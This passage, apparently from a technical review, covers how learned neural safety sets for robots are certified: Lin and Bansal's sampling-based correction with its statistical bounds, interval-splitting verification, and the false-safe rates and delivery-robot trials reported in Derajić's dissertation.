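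If the number of samples N is at least (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), then with confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the final set is unsafe. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this requires 75,683 samples, about twice as many as the zero-failure formula requires. The procedure restarts its count after every round with a collision, but with such a small β, a few restarts hardly affect the confidence.

Lin and Bansal tested the correction on a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle with a radius of 0.25 metres. They deliberately trained one network for only 8,000 rounds instead of 100,000. It needed a correction of 0.3728, larger than the obstacle's radius. The fully trained network needed a correction of −0.0016, so its safe set could grow slightly. A further check of a million states from each corrected set found 3 and 32 violations.

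In a problem with nine state variables, where three cars had to avoid one another, the correction removed 26 per cent of the learned safe set. Applying the same correction everywhere can cause part of such a loss. The under-trained network made its worst errors at certain headings, but the correction shrank the safe set at every heading. When Lin and Bansal divided the states into ten groups by predicted error and corrected each group separately, the recovered set grew by 35 per cent.

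Lin and Bansal's follow-up work addresses a related problem, in which a few outliers force a large correction. By accepting some collisions among the samples, they increased the certified safe volume for the three cars from 0.56 to 0.81. The guaranteed safe share of that volume fell from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent, so the permitted unsafe share became 26 times as large.

These percentages come from random starting states rather than the states a robot visits. A safety filter often lets the robot travel along the boundary of the safe set. If the remaining unsafe states lie there, the robot may meet them far more often than one time in a thousand. The tests also simulate the same model that the network learned from, without disturbances, so they can reveal learning errors but not the effects of wind or of a delay that the model omits.

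### Verifying every state

Neural-network verification can bound a network's output for every state in a region, not just a sample of states. For example, the small network max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) has outputs from 0 to 1 when x is between 0 and 2. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so simple interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 2, which is too loose to prove that the output is never negative. The verifier can prove this by splitting the inputs at x = 1 and bounding each half separately, which gives a lower bound of 0 for both halves.

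Splitting, like the grids used to check Lyapunov functions, takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows. Better algorithms split only where necessary, but the computation can still grow exponentially. For a barrier function, the verifier must also bound the network's gradient and the robot's dynamics, since the barrier condition contains both.

A completed verification rules out learning errors throughout the region, but only for the model of the robot that the verifier used. If that model is linearised or ignores the robot's feet, the proof does not cover the resulting differences between the model and the real robot.

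### A navigation system without a certificate

Derajić's dissertation, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (October 2026), reports extensive tests of learned safety functions but no proof that the complete system is safe. Derajić writes that collision-free runs support a formal certificate but cannot replace one.

The predicted safe set cannot include the inside of a detected obstacle, however badly the network has learned. The network learns only a correction r(x) ≥ 0, which the method subtracts from a directly computed clearance c(x), so the result can never exceed the clearance. The set can still include states in which the robot is moving too fast to stop.

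Derajić measured such errors by simulating runs from states that the network had classified as safe. With the best training method, the false-safe rate averaged below 1.2 per cent on each of 15 simulated systems, which had up to 13 state variables. On the seven smallest systems, the learned sets also overlapped the numerical solutions by 93 to 99.8 per cent.

These checks were necessary because a low training error can be misleading. A sufficiently negative constant satisfies the reachability equation everywhere but classifies every state as unsafe. Networks trained on the equation alone failed even on a pendulum with two state variables. They classified either no states as safe or only unsafe ones.

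The simulated runs were time-limited and used the controller implied by the network. The robot itself used a barrier filter that could relax its constraint when necessary, and Derajić did not verify the barrier condition analytically. The false-safe rates therefore do not directly measure the safety of the deployed filter.

One of the dissertation's tests varied the time step used to generate training data for an underwater vehicle but kept the number of steps at 40, so a shorter step also shortened the look-ahead. With the shortest step, 0.02 seconds, the false-safe rate was 3.94 per cent, but the look-ahead was only 0.8 seconds, which is less than the vehicle's braking time. With the longest step, 0.4 seconds, the false-safe rate was 0.51 per cent, but the usable safe set was about 11 per cent smaller than with the best setting. The higher false-safe rate at the shortest step therefore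 cannot be attributed to the finer step alone.

A physical delivery robot completed ten trials without a collision while one or two pedestrians deliberately crossed its path. Even if the trials were independent, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the collision rate was below about 26 per cent.

The barrier value briefly became negative as the pedestrians passed. Derajić suggests model mismatch, estimation errors and commands held constant between updates as possible causes. The trials do not show how much each contributed. To compensate for such errors, Derajić had made the robot and pedestrians 5 centimetres larger in training. Repeating the trials with a smaller margin would show how much of the 5 centimetres the robot needs.

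Derajić suggests that scenario optimisation or conformal prediction could turn the simulation results into a probabilistic guarantee. The simulated quadrotor had a false-safe rate of 1.07 per cent, so its guarantee would have to allow for a rate at least that high, unless a correction like Lin and Bansal's first shrank the safe set.
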